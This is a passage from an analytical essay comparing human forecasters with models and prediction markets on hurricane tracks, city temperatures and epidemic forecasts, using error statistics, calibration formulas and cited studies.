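Forecasters defend the official track partly because it changes less from one forecast to the next, which helps people who plan evacuations. When a new model run shifts, they tend to move their track only part of the way towards it until later runs confirm the change. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much successive forecasts changed at lead times of around four and five days. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts changed notably less than those of the GFS, the ECMWF model, the UK model and HCCA, and were more accurate than all four. A simple consensus was about as accurate as the official forecast but less steady.

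Hurricane Lowell is the best example from 2026 in the forecasters' favor. It reached Category 5 in the Pacific, and in the three days before its closest approach to Hawaii its track shifted well to the east, putting Kauai and Niihau at risk of a direct hit. GDMI had the smallest average error, but Franklin also looked at successive forecasts for the time of closest approach, starting five days ahead, and concluded that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner than GDMI and with steadier timing.

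Both findings can be true, because the average covers all lead times over the storm's whole life, while people in Hawaii cared mostly about one moment. The official forecast may well have been more useful to them. But this is a single storm, chosen after the fact to illustrate the point.

Forecasters' caution in responding to new model runs probably explains only part of GDMI's advantage in accuracy. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, GDMI's error grew from 56.7 miles at four days to 87.3 at five, or about 1.3 miles per hour of lead time. At that rate, a forecaster who always reissued the GDMI track from six hours earlier would have missed by about 64 miles at four days. The official forecast missed by 77.8, about the error of a GDMI forecast nearly 17 hours old. These figures come from one season and assume that error grew steadily between four and five days, but the gap looks too big for caution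 alone to explain. The forecasters probably also gave too much weight to weaker models, which is understandable in GDMI's first season, when it had no track record.

Waiting for a second run does not always reduce accuracy either. Suppose two successive runs forecast the same landfall point, the older with an error spread of 60 miles and the newer with 50. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture gives the older run about a third of the weight and has a spread of 47 miles, so it is both steadier and more accurate than the newer run alone. If the correlation is 0.83, the best mixture gives the older run no weight. A forecaster who still gave it a third would have a spread of about 51 miles, which is slightly less accurate but would mean fewer reversals.

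A computer can do this kind of smoothing too, so the case for the forecasters depends on whether they can tell a lasting shift from a passing jump better than a plain average of the last two or three runs. Franklin's reading of Lowell suggests that they sometimes can. A fair test would compare the official forecasts of the past two seasons with a smoothed GDMI on both error and steadiness.

Larger ensembles should also reduce the jumps. If the runs' five-day positions have a standard deviation of about 100 miles along one axis, the average of 50 runs varies by about 14 miles by chance, and the average of 1,000 runs by about 3 miles. DeepMind began offering ensembles of up to 1,000 runs in 2026. Larger ensembles cannot remove jumps caused by a change in the starting analysis, because every run uses the same one.

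### What further seasons would settle

Another two or three Atlantic seasons should show whether GDMI's lead over the official forecast at ranges up to three days is real. Under the 18-hour rule that DeMaria and colleagues use, the 103 three-day forecasts in 2025 amount to about 34 independent ones. If the difference between the official error and GDMI's has a standard deviation of 60 miles, the average difference has a standard error of about 10 miles, so the observed 15 miles is only one and a half standard errors from zero. Three seasons of that size with the same average difference would raise this to two and a half. The five-day comparison will take longer because fewer storms last that long.

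The model will not stay the same for three seasons. Google changed the program that extracts storm tracks in September 2025 and put a new version of the model into operation the next month, so a score over several years would mix different models. Google has since released the code and the trained networks, as Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains, so researchers can rerun one fixed version on past storms. The 2023 and 2024 seasons would be especially useful, since the people who made the official forecasts in those years had never seen GDMI. Comparing their forecasts with the model's would show how good forecasters were without it, and the same comparison for 2025 and 2026 would show how much they gained by reading it. The version for each year would have to be trained only on earlier storms, as in the tests by Alet and colleagues.

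As forecasters come to trust GDMI, their track will move closer to it and the difference in error will shrink. A tie would then be weak evidence of human skill, because the forecasters could have copied the model. A regression that estimates $\beta$, the weight the forecaster's change deserves, would help show whether they add skill or copy. It should start from the best available consensus with GDMI included, because Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to a weighted consensus improved it substantially. If $\beta$ for track stays near zero over several seasons, the centre could let the consensus set the track and have its staff spend the time on wind speed and warnings.

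The evidence that models can match forecasters is weaker for wind speed. The forecasters' advantage in predicting rapid intensification could disappear if larger ensembles improve the warnings at short lead times, or if the ECMWF's correction works as well in real time as it did on past storms. HCCA's lead in early September 2026 suggests that a corrected consensus may be the first to overtake the forecasters. The three Category 5 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific that year will be a demanding test once the centre finishes their best tracks.

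## Do weather betting markets know more than public forecasts?

Traders in weather contracts can see the models' forecasts before they bet, just as hurricane forecasters can before they issue their own. Traders have predicted daily high temperatures in US cities more accurately than every public forecast researchers compared them with. However, averaging the public forecasts closes most of that gap, and the evidence on hurricanes comes mainly from one university experiment and a single storm.

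### From prices to a forecast

Kalshi sells each city's high temperature as a ladder of contracts, with an open-ended contract at the top and another at the bottom. The forecast is the sum of each price times the middle of its range, but a contract on "88°F or higher" has no middle. Crosier spreads the price of an open-ended contract over the next fifteen whole degrees and gives each degree 0.55 times as much probability as the one before it. The contract's average then lies about 1.2 degrees beyond its edge. For an invented ladder:

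| Contract | Price (dollars) | Centre (°F) | Price × centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81°F or lower | 0.10 | 79.8 | 7.98 |
| 82–83°F | 0.25 | 82.5 | 20.63 |
| 84–85°F | 0.35 | 84.5 | 29.58 |
| 86–87°F | 0.20 | 86.5 | 17.30 |
| 88°F or higher | 0.10 | 89.2 | 8.92 |

The products add up to 84.4°F, which is the market's forecast.

ForecastEx contracts pay out if the high exceeds a stated temperature. Patrick Brown, who heads climate analytics at Interactive Brokers, looks for the temperature at which such a contract would cost 50 cents. At the prices above, a contract on more than 83°F would cost 65 cents and one on more than 85°F would cost 30, so the 50-cent point is about 83.9°F, which he rounds to 84. His figure is a median and Crosier's is a mean, but the difference matters little, since Crosier also calculated medians, which agreed with the means to within 0.05°F overall.

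Real contracts have two prices, what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Crosier uses the midpoint, which means little if buyers offer 10 cents and sellers ask 80. He therefore dropped ladders with fewer than three quoted contracts, a gap of more than 50 cents between the two prices, or midpoints that added up to less than 70 cents or more than $1.30. This removed 14 percent of the observations, nearly all from 2022 to 2024.

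### Kalshi against six public forecasts

Crosier covered New York, Chicago, Miami, Austin, Philadelphia, Denver and Los Angeles up to 12 August 2026, a total of 7,590 city-days. He compared the prices with six public products. Besides the National Blend of Models, these were the official forecast that Weather Service staff edit, MOS from the GFS, the ECMWF forecast, HRRR (a US physics-based model with a fine grid) and LAMP, a statistical forecast for individual stations that takes in live readings. The root-mean-square errors, in degrees Fahrenheit, were:

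| Forecast | 11 a.m. Eastern, day before | Evening before | Morning of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| National Blend | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.12 |
| LAMP | 2.83 | 2.63 | 2.19 |
| Official | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GFS MOS | 3.17 | 2.95 | 2.69 |
| HRRR | 3.32 | 3.07 | 2.63 |
| ECMWF | 3.31 | 3.16 | 2.68 |

Kalshi's lead over the Blend was 10 percent at the opening hour and 11 percent on the final morning. The official forecast was less accurate than the Blend, which forecasters use as their starting point, though it may have been the older of the two at the hour of comparison.

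Kalshi's lead over the Blend was largest where the weather was hardest to forecast, and it disappeared in Miami. Cold fronts seldom reach South Florida, and the Blend's forecast from the previous morning had an error of only 1.6°F there, against 2.6 to 3.5°F in the other six cities. Miami's traders stayed within 2°F of the Blend on 98 percent of days, while Chicago's differed from it by 2°F or more on 20 percent. The same pattern held across seasons. Kalshi led by 10 to 16 percent from November to June, when the Blend missed by 3°F or more, and by only 1 to 4 percent from July to October, when it missed by about 2°F.

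Crosier also measured how far the Blend and the market move towards each other between the Blend's hourly updates. After a typical disagreement between the two, the Blend shifted 0.063°F towards the market. After a typical revision of the Blend, the market shifted 0.016°F towards the Blend. The Blend's shift was about four times as large because a typical disagreement is 1.49°F and a typical revision only 0.43°F. Per degree of disagreement or revision, the two shifts are nearly the same, at 0.042 and 0.037°F. The Blend does not use prices as an input, so its movement towards the market shows only that traders reacted earlier to the same weather. By its last update, the Blend had closed just 15 percent of its gap with the market.

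Prices barely moved when the Blend changed. In Chicago, a 1°F revision came with a total price movement of about 0.02°F just before and after publication. Crosier infers that the update contained nothing new to traders, but they could also have been ignoring useful information. If so, the Blend's revisions would predict the market's later errors, which would be easy to check with his data.

His figures also give a rough estimate of $\beta$, the weight that the market's departure from the Blend deserves. If $E_B$ and $E_M$ are the errors of the Blend and the market, and $s$ is the typical gap between their forecasts, then

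$$\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E_B^2 - E_M^2}{s^2}\right)$$

With evening errors of 2.45°F for the Blend and 2.21°F for the market, and a typical gap of 1.49°F between the two forecasts, $\beta$ is about 0.75. So when the Blend forecasts 80°F and the market 84°F, the best forecast is about 83°F. If prices were the best possible forecast given everything the traders knew, $\beta$ would be 1. The estimate assumes that both forecasts are right on average and that the typical gap, which Crosier measured over all hours, also holds in the evening. Mixing the forecasts reduces the error only slightly, from the market's 2.21°F to about 2.18°F.

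### What the traders add

Most of Kalshi's lead over the Blend comes from better averaging. Crosier fitted weights to the six public products for each city and refitted them every day using only earlier days. Kalshi beat this mix by 3.1 percent at the opening hour, 4.3 percent in the evening and 3.0 percent on the final morning. At the opening hour, a plain average of the six did slightly better than the fitted weights and cut Kalshi's lead to 2.1 percent. Anyone could therefore have had roughly four-fifths of the traders' advantage over the Blend at that hour by averaging six free forecasts.

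The remaining lead is also less certain. On the final morning it was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it shrank to 0.7 percent when Crosier put the thinly traded ladders back in. At the two earlier times the lead stayed significant, at 1.9 and 3.2 percent.

Live station readings explain part of Kalshi's remaining lead over the mix, but only on the day itself. Without LAMP, the only product that updates from those readings, the lead on the final morning would have been 6.4 percent instead of 3.0. At the opening hour the day before, dropping LAMP raised the lead only from 3.1 to 3.3 percent. The archive Crosier used keeps only four of LAMP's 24 daily runs, so its evening forecast was four hours old. Someone using the hourly version might have narrowed the evening gap further.

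Private models are the most likely source of the rest, although nobody has measured their share. Carrier Management (2026) describes people at two companies who trade using their company's learned weather models. Marvin Gabler, the head of the Swiss company Jua, bets on Polymarket's temperature contracts with money from friends and family. WindBorne Systems, which launches its own weather balloons, encouraged an intern to trade on its forecasts. Crosier's six products apparently include no learned model, so a trader using a free one would also seem to have private information.

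Some of the traders' edge may come from knowing the thermometers rather than the weather. WindBorne's chief executive said that trading taught him how noisy official stations are, since a sensor in direct sun can read too high. A trader who knows that a station reads a degree warm on still, sunny afternoons will predict the settlement better than a model of the surrounding air. This makes the trader money but doesn't help a farmer ten miles away. MOS and LAMP are fitted to past station readings, which include the same quirks, so this advantage over them should be small.

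Traders can profit from weather contracts without expertise in meteorology. One of the highest earners on Polymarket's weather contracts is a German law student with no background in the subject. Another successful trader, a Finnish programmer who had made about $33,000 since October, called his own bets "completely worthless" to society. Traders can make money by spotting contracts that others have mispriced, which makes the price more accurate but doesn't necessarily add information that public forecasts lack.

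### The ForecastEx comparisons

A second set of results comes from Brown, whose employer is an affiliate of ForecastEx and gains if people trust ForecastEx's prices. *Prediction markets might already be the best source for today's weather forecast* (Brown, 2026) compared ForecastEx with LAMP over one week in March. By mid-April, Brown had 501 city-days from 24 cities. ForecastEx's average error was 1.95°F, 25 percent lower than LAMP's 2.61°F. Their errors were nearly equal 24 hours before the end of the target day, but ForecastEx's was about 55 percent lower in the last six hours.

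That last figure overstates the traders' skill. Six hours before midnight, the day's high has usually already happened, so anyone can look it up. In Brown's own example, Los Angeles on 17 March, the airport had reached 90°F by 11 a.m., yet the LAMP forecast for the day's high was still 86°F, which any user would have known was too low. Crosier raised every public forecast to at least the highest temperature already recorded that day. He also corrected the daily highs built from LAMP's hourly forecasts, which run 1 to 2°F too low. Brown's articles describe neither adjustment, and the two together might account for much of the gap.

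His later work makes fairer comparisons. Brown (2026), in *Fair Value Weather & Climate*, ranked ForecastEx first of 12 forecasts for one week in August, with an average error of 1.27°F against 1.57°F for the next best. He used forecasts from between 5 p.m. the day before and 5 a.m. on the day, before anyone could have seen the afternoon peak. According to Crosier, a working paper that Brown finished in September covers twenty forecast products over seven months. The market beat each of them, but its lead over a bias-corrected combination was much smaller. Crosier found the same on a different exchange, so the small lead over the combined public forecasts is probably real, at least in actively traded markets.

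### Prices that are too confident

A market's average can be accurate while its probabilities are wrong. If traders put 60 percent on the middle range and 20 percent on each neighbour when the true chances are 40 percent and 30 percent each, the mean is the same, but anyone who reads the prices as probabilities will be too confident in the middle range.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* tests for this across 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its weather results come from 26,911 contracts on Kalshi alone. The method fits the curve

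$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the price and $q$ the share of contracts that paid out. Prices are well calibrated if $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. If $b$ is below 1, they are too close to 0 or 100 percent. For weather, $b$ was between 0.69 and 0.97 at every horizon within 48 hours of closing, and above 1 at longer ones. It was lowest in the last hour, when a 90-cent contract would have paid out about 82 percent of the time if $a$ was near 0. Over all horizons, a weather contract at 75 cents paid out about 69 percent of the time.

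The paper suggests that traders overreact to forecasts, pushing a price too far when a model shows a storm, but it does not test this. In the final hours, the cause may instead be overconfidence about the official report. Kalshi's temperature contracts settle on the whole calendar day, so late trades are often bets on what the report will show for a peak that has already passed. Traders may be too sure that the report will match the hourly readings they have seen. Qiu and Qiu found that favourites on Polymarket were overpriced six hours before the day's peak, which suggests that overconfidence also sets in earlier.

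The bias is modest overall. Across price bands, weather prices differed from the payout rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for politics. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises a larger study of about a million questions on four platforms. In that study, stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

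### What the prices say about extremes

None of this shows that traders foresee dangerous weather better than forecasters do. Crosier's scores average over all days, most of which are ordinary. The ladder also gives little information about extremes. If the top contract is "100°F or higher", its price is the same whether traders expect 101°F or 110°F. The analyst has to assume how the contract's probability is spread above 100°F, and Crosier's rule puts 95 percent of it within five degrees of the contract's edge.

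The traders' lead is also smallest in the hottest part of the year. Crosier calculates that cutting the temperature error by a third of a degree would reduce scheduling error on Chicago's grid by over 100 megawatts on a summer day, because each extra degree adds 340 to 480 megawatts to the evening peak. But a third of a degree is the average improvement for the whole year. In summer, the lead is 1 to 4 percent of an error of about 2°F, or 0.02 to 0.08°F. If Chicago's summers follow the pattern for all seven cities, that would reduce scheduling error by roughly 7 to 38 megawatts. The traders' forecasts are more likely to help in cold outbreaks, since their lead was large in winter, but Crosier did not score cold outbreaks separately.

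In 2026, ForecastEx introduced contracts on hurricane gusts, with thresholds from 70 to 200 mph. According to Interactive Brokers, each contract settles on the strongest three-second gust that the risk firm Reask calculates for a location. A season with few Atlantic hurricanes will provide little data for scoring the market's forecasts.

### The Hurricane Futures Market

The most careful study of traders and hurricanes is a much older one, *The Miami Hurricane Event Market (MAHEM)* (Letson, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). Researchers at the University of Miami and a colleague at the University of Iowa created an exchange on which each contract stood for one segment of the US coastline and paid one dollar if the storm came ashore there. The paper explains that the exchange was meant mainly to show what people know, and only secondarily to predict. If prices changed sharply when the National Hurricane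 Center issued a forecast, for example, traders must have valued that forecast highly.

*Evolution of Subjective Hurricane Risk Perceptions* (Kelly, Letson and colleagues, 2009) calculated how far prices should move under Bayes' rule, which sets how much new evidence should change a probability. A forecast that largely repeats an earlier one should hardly move the price, and a forecast that is often wrong should move it less than a reliable one. Traders' reactions to official and unofficial track forecasts were broadly consistent with the rule, but they depended on how good the traders thought each source was. Traders gave the official forecast less weight when they suspected it of bias and had a credible alternative.

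They used a third source less well. It was the least accurate, and they gave it less weight, although its errors had relatively little in common with those of the other sources. A weak forecast with independent errors can still improve a mixture, so giving it less weight may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

The traders still predicted landfalls more accurately than the track forecasts did, except when a storm was close to landfall. A likely reason is favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Suppose a storm has a 91 percent chance of hitting one segment and a 1 percent chance of hitting each of nine others. If traders pay 2 cents for each of the nine, those contracts cost 18 cents and leave only 82 cents for the favourite, which should cost 91. Earlier in the storm's life no segment has a high probability,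 so the same bias does less harm.

Traders earn little by correcting such prices. A trader who sells a 2-cent contract worth 1 cent must set aside 98 cents to earn an expected profit of 1 cent, before fees. Short-term weather contracts on Kalshi have the opposite bias, in which favourites cost too much, so a correction learned on one market could make another market's prices less accurate.

Official track forecasts have improved a lot since those seasons, and learned models have appeared, so traders who beat the guidance of the 2000s may have nothing to add to GDMI's guidance.

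### Thin markets and bad incentives

A market price can be out of date when few people are trading. From the afternoon of 24 October 2025, more than four days before Hurricane Melissa reached Cuba, DeepMind's runs put the chance of a major landfall there at between two-thirds and three-quarters. On the 24th and 25th the ForecastEx price stayed at 29 percent, the seasonal figure at which the contract had opened, because hardly anyone was trading it. Brown notes that the odds began to move only on 26 October. Since the major landfall did happen, a forecast of 29 percent has a Brier score of 0.50 and one of 70 percent scores 0.09, where lower is better. Brown stresses the market's better record after 26 October, but that record leaves out the days when residents would have had the most time to leave.

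Other markets have had the same trouble. In September 2025, Interactive Brokers published a simple calculation from past seasons suggesting that ForecastEx's prices on the year's hurricane counts were too high. In politics, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that Kalshi's prices were usually accurate, but less so for contracts on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and drew little money. Gabler finds that the temperature markets are still too small for a sizeable fund. But weather trading on Kalshi is growing fast, and Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that it is on course to reach $1.1 billion a year.

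One remedy is for a sponsor to provide the stakes. Mark Roulston, a planetary scientist who runs such markets at Lancaster University, recruits researchers to bet with money from an organisation that wants the forecast, such as the foundation of a French reinsurer. Participants keep their winnings, so experts have a reason to trade without other bettors having to lose money. His competitions cover seasonal cyclone counts and the timing of El Niño, but a storm that develops in five days would leave little time to recruit anyone.

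More money also gives people more reason to tamper with the result. On 6 and 15 April 2026, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded sudden, unexplained jumps in temperature. Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *The Business of Betting on Natural Disasters*, report that one Polymarket user made nearly 14,000 dollars on the first jump and another turned 119 dollars into more than 21,000 on the second. Polymarket moved its contract to another airport. French authorities were still investigating at the end of August. Kalshi now settles on data from The Weather Company, which checks readings against nearby stations and model output. These checks should catch a thermometer that someone has heated, but they can't stop someone from causing the event people are betting on.

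Kalshi refuses to list wildfire contracts because someone could start a fire to win a bet. Its spokesman, Jack Such, told Helhoski and VanderKnyff that wildfires and hurricanes differ little as sources of information, but that "a human can't start a hurricane". The economist Robin Hanson thinks the fear of manipulation is overblown, since people could also sabotage a company after betting against its shares and almost never do. But arson takes far less effort than sabotaging a company, and a large bet would make it profitable. Refusing the contracts also shuts out the scattered local knowledge that Hayek described, such as which slopes are dry and where the crews are. That knowledge probably matters more for forecasting a fire than for forecasting tomorrow's high temperature.

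Polymarket offered wildfire contracts in August 2025, when traders bet more than 1.2 million dollars on fires in Los Angeles. Neither exchange had any active wildfire markets a year later, although the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had not specifically banned them.

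## Can models forecast epidemics when people change their behaviour?

When people react to an epidemic by staying at home, growth slows, and forecasts that assumed no change in behaviour turn out too high. Only a handful of epidemics have scored comparisons between models and human forecasters. In the best-known comparison, volunteers forecast COVID-19 cases better than models did during a winter of lockdowns. For seasonal illnesses, large ensembles of models have been very hard to beat.

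### The renewal equation

The renewal equation, which Bosse and colleagues used for their COVID-19 forecasts, computes new infections from past ones:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s\, I_{t-s}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of people newly infected on day $t$, and $R_t$ is the reproduction number, which is the number of new infections per infected person. The weight $w_s$ is the share of a person's onward infections that happen $s$ days after their own, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose half of these infections happen after four days and half after six. If 1,000 people were infected four days ago and 800 six days ago, the weighted sum is 900, and a reproduction number of 1.2 gives 1,080 new infections today.

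If each generation of infections takes the same number of days, $g$, and the reproduction number stays constant, infections multiply by $R$ once per generation:

$$I(t) = I(0)\, R^{\,t/g}$$

If an epidemic causes 10,000 cases a week and each generation of infections takes five days, a reproduction number of 1.2 leads to about 16,700 weekly cases after two weeks (2.8 generations). If people cut their contacts and the reproduction number falls to 0.9, weekly cases fall to about 7,400. Uncertainty about the reproduction number also widens the range of forecast cases quickly as lead time grows. A reproduction number between 1.1 and 1.3 gives 13,100 to 20,800 weekly cases after two weeks, and 17,100 to 43,500 after four.

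These figures leave out the delay between infection and reporting. People take days to develop symptoms, get tested and enter the statistics. Suppose the delay is a week and a lockdown cuts the reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.9 today. The count will keep rising for another week, to 12,900, because it still reflects infections from before the lockdown. A modeller who then fits the equation to those counts will still estimate a reproduction number of 1.2 and forecast 21,500 cases two weeks later, when the actual count will be about 9,600. A model that continues the recent trend therefore makes some of its worst forecasts just as the reported count peaks.

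That forecast could still be useful. An official deciding whether to close schools may want to know what will happen if nobody does anything, and a model can estimate this by holding the reproduction number constant. Bosse and colleagues distinguish such projections from forecasts, which should allow for whatever people are likely to do. If a projection frightens a government into acting, it will look like a bad forecast afterwards, so scoring it against the outcome understates its value.

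### Germany and Poland in the winter of 2020–21

Research teams usually submit epidemic forecasts to a forecast hub, a shared repository with a weekly deadline. Each team gives a set of percentiles, often 23, for every place and every week ahead. The organisers combine the entries, often by taking the median at each percentile, and score them once the counts are reported.

Bosse and colleagues submitted forecasts from a crowd of volunteers and from their renewal model to the German and Polish forecast hub every week from October 2020 to March 2021. They compared each method's average weighted interval score, for which lower is better, with that of an ensemble of the hub's other entries, which contained five models on average. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 0.89 times the ensemble's, and the renewal model's was 1.40 times. The crowd's case forecasts scored better than both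 at every lead time from one to four weeks.

In October, when German cases were growing exponentially, the renewal model's forecasts were slightly better than the others. The government announced a partial lockdown on 2 November, and cases peaked later that month. No method forecast the peak, and the renewal model overshot it badly. The volunteers adjusted fastest to the fall and the hub ensemble slowest. The volunteers may have known about the lockdown, and perhaps also about stricter testing rules from 11 November, which would lower the case count even if infections stayed the same. They also adjusted first in Poland.

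The crowd was far too confident. Its 50 percent ranges for cases contained the outcome 36 percent of the time at two weeks and 5 percent at four weeks, and its 90 percent ranges contained it 55 and 38 percent of the time. It won because its central estimates were closer to the outcome. Widening the volunteers' ranges by formula would probably have improved their score further.

Combining the sources also helped in forecasting cases. Adding the crowd and the renewal model to the hub ensemble improved its score by 10 percent two weeks ahead, making it about as good as the crowd alone. Three and four weeks ahead, adding only the renewal model made the ensemble worse.

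The models did better on deaths. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 1.26 times the ensemble's. The reason is that today's deaths follow from cases that officials have already counted:

$$D_t = c \sum_{d \ge 0} \xi_d\, C_{t-d}$$

Here $C$ is reported cases, $c$ is the share of cases that end in death, and $\xi_d$ is the share of those deaths that occur $d$ days after the report. If 2 percent of cases die and the typical delay is three weeks, 10,000 cases this week lead to about 200 deaths roughly three weeks later, whatever people do in the meantime. Human forecasters have to guess at such delays, which a computer applies exactly.

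The team's other models support this explanation. A model built on the death equation scored 1.22 at two weeks, slightly better than the crowd. The renewal model, which forecast deaths from past deaths alone, scored 1.79. At three and four weeks, the death equation needs cases that haven't happened yet, so its model used case forecasts from the renewal model and did worse than the crowd.

The study was small, and some crowd forecasts combined only two people's estimates. Most volunteers stopped after one week, and the only two who took part every week were members of the research team. The crowd beat the renewal model partly because its forecasts averaged several people's estimates, while the renewal model was a single model. The comparison with the ensemble is fairer, but that ensemble was small too. A few very large errors dominate all the average scores, and the study covered only one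 winter in two neighbouring countries, so a different November could have changed the ranking.

### Asking people for the reproduction number

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. A public tournament with small cash prizes drew forecasts from 90 accounts, with a median of 17 participants a week. Most people again took part only once, and members of the research team supplied 22 percent of the forecasts.

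Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, as before, or forecast the reproduction number and leave the rest to a model. The second method is an attractive division of labour. People judge how behaviour will change, and the computer handles generations and delays. These are the scores two weeks ahead, relative to the European hub's ensemble, so that figures below 1 beat it:

| Forecast | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
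|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The log scale measures forecast errors as ratios. A forecast of 100,000 cases when 50,000 occur is wrong by a factor of two, and so is a forecast of 5,000 when 10,000 occur. The two errors count the same on the log scale, but the first counts ten times as much on the ordinary scale. Caution near a peak therefore improves a forecaster's score more on the ordinary scale, while predicting a rise when numbers are still small improves it more on the log scale.

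Whether the people or the hub ensemble scored better on cases depended on the scale used. The ensemble tended to forecast lower numbers than the people did, which worsened its log-scale scores during the rise in June. But after cases peaked on 17 July, every method forecast too many, and the people overshot by more. Forecasts made on 19 July for the end of the month worsened scores on the ordinary scale the most. The last UK restrictions ended that day, so anyone reasoning from policy would have expected more cases. In Germany, by contrast, the news had pointed towards the turn in cases.

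Forecasts made through the reproduction number were about as accurate as direct forecasts for cases but failed for deaths. The method assumed that the ratio of deaths to cases would stay at its recent level, but vaccination was lowering it and the European football championship was probably shifting infections towards younger people. Participants could not see the death forecast their answers implied or change the ratio. The approach deserves another trial with those two faults fixed, because this result is only weak evidence against it.

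In the tournament, people's direct forecasts beat the ensemble on deaths, unlike in Germany and Poland, where people forecast cases better than the models did but deaths worse. This may be because people recognised that a smaller share of cases were ending in death before some models reflected it. Because the ensemble included the crowd's own forecasts, this comparison understates any gap between the two.

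### Familiar diseases

Influenza returns every winter, so people and models both have many past seasons to learn from. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes Epicast, a website that showed volunteers the curves of earlier US flu seasons and asked them to draw the rest of the current one. The volunteers were forecasting the share of patients with flu-like symptoms, and the median of their drawings became the Epicast forecast. An average of 16 people a week took part in 2014–15 and 12 in 2015–16.

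In forecasts one to four weeks ahead, Epicast had a smaller error more than half the time when compared with each of four statistical systems. It was one of two winners of the 2014–15 contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and one of three the following year. The statistical systems nearly always scored better on probabilities for the season's peak, though. As in the COVID-19 studies, Epicast's short-range forecasts were least accurate for the week that turned out to be the peak.

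Those four systems were single competitors, and an ensemble of many is harder to beat. The CDC's flu hub, FluSight, now combines forecasts from about 30 teams (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons of entries up to 2024–25 and found that no type of model was consistently the best. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine-learning ones before the pandemic, when the target was flu-like illness, but not since the hub switched to hospital admissions. The CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

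The review also found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to be more accurate. They may have learned from their mistakes, or weak teams may have dropped out. If learning explains it, modellers' judgement still matters in epidemic forecasting, but they use it when building and repairing their models rather than when issuing the forecast.

Experienced officials can also give a reasonable forecast in minutes. On 20 November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*) gave 114 people at a US workshop for public health officials and modellers five minutes to answer each of two questions about Pennsylvania's coming flu season. The participants gave a 25 percent probability to the correct range for the share of cases that would be of the H3 type, which often causes more severe illness, while a simple model gave it 6 percent. For peak hospital admissions,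 the participants gave the correct range a 5 percent probability and the model gave it 7 percent.

The experts and the model both did badly on the second question, about the peak. The peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons, and several experts said they had based their forecasts on those seasons. Hoyt and colleagues credit the experts with avoiding implausible outcomes, such as a peak below 200, which the model gave a 21 percent chance. That outcome was unlikely, but the peak had been about 200 only three years before. The study covered only two questions in one state and one season, so it mainly shows that a quick poll of officials can match a simple model.

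### New outbreaks

Farrow and colleagues also asked 12 experts to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, through 55 countries and territories in the Americas in 2014–15. The virus was new to most of the region, so there were no earlier seasons to show them. One week ahead, fewer than one forecast in three was within 10 percent of the reported count. Ten weeks ahead, more than half were off by over 50 percent.

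The evidence that people lost to models in this case is weak, though later papers cite it as an example. The forecasts were entered in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They were not among the six winners, but the organisers told the team that they ranked in the top quarter. *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* explains that the judges marked entries on methodology as well as accuracy, so a low place could reflect either. It also reports, from a cursory analysis, that simpler models seemed to beat complex ones. That is plausible for a new outbreak, because complex models require estimating many quantities from very little data.

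Ebola provides a closer comparison. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 experts in the last months of the 2018–20 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experts estimated how many cases each health zone would report in the following month. Two models did the same. One of them, called a gravity model, weighted the infection that passes between zones $i$ and $j$ by

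$$w_{ij} = \frac{P_i P_j}{d_{ij}^{\,k}}$$

where $P$ is population, $d$ is distance and $k$ is a number fitted to the outbreak. If $k$ is 2, doubling the distance cuts the weight to a quarter.

Overall, the experts' average forecast scored about as well as the models. The gravity model best predicted which zones would have at least two cases, a risk the experts overestimated. The models scored particularly badly in March, when there were no cases and most experts correctly expected few. The experts knew that the response teams were gaining control, while the models projected the previous 60 days forward.

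The experts' clearest advantage over the models was in zones that the interviewers had not listed. Each expert could name further zones at risk, and the experts' average forecast for these beat both models every month. Combining it with the models' forecasts made it less accurate. Only two of these zones, Butembo and Katwa, went on to have two or more cases. Both did so in December, and only two of the ten experts interviewed that month had named them, so the advantage rests on very few events. The models had fresher data than some experts, who gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, but some experts may have seen the models' results on a public dashboard.

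### Crowds and hubs in recent winters

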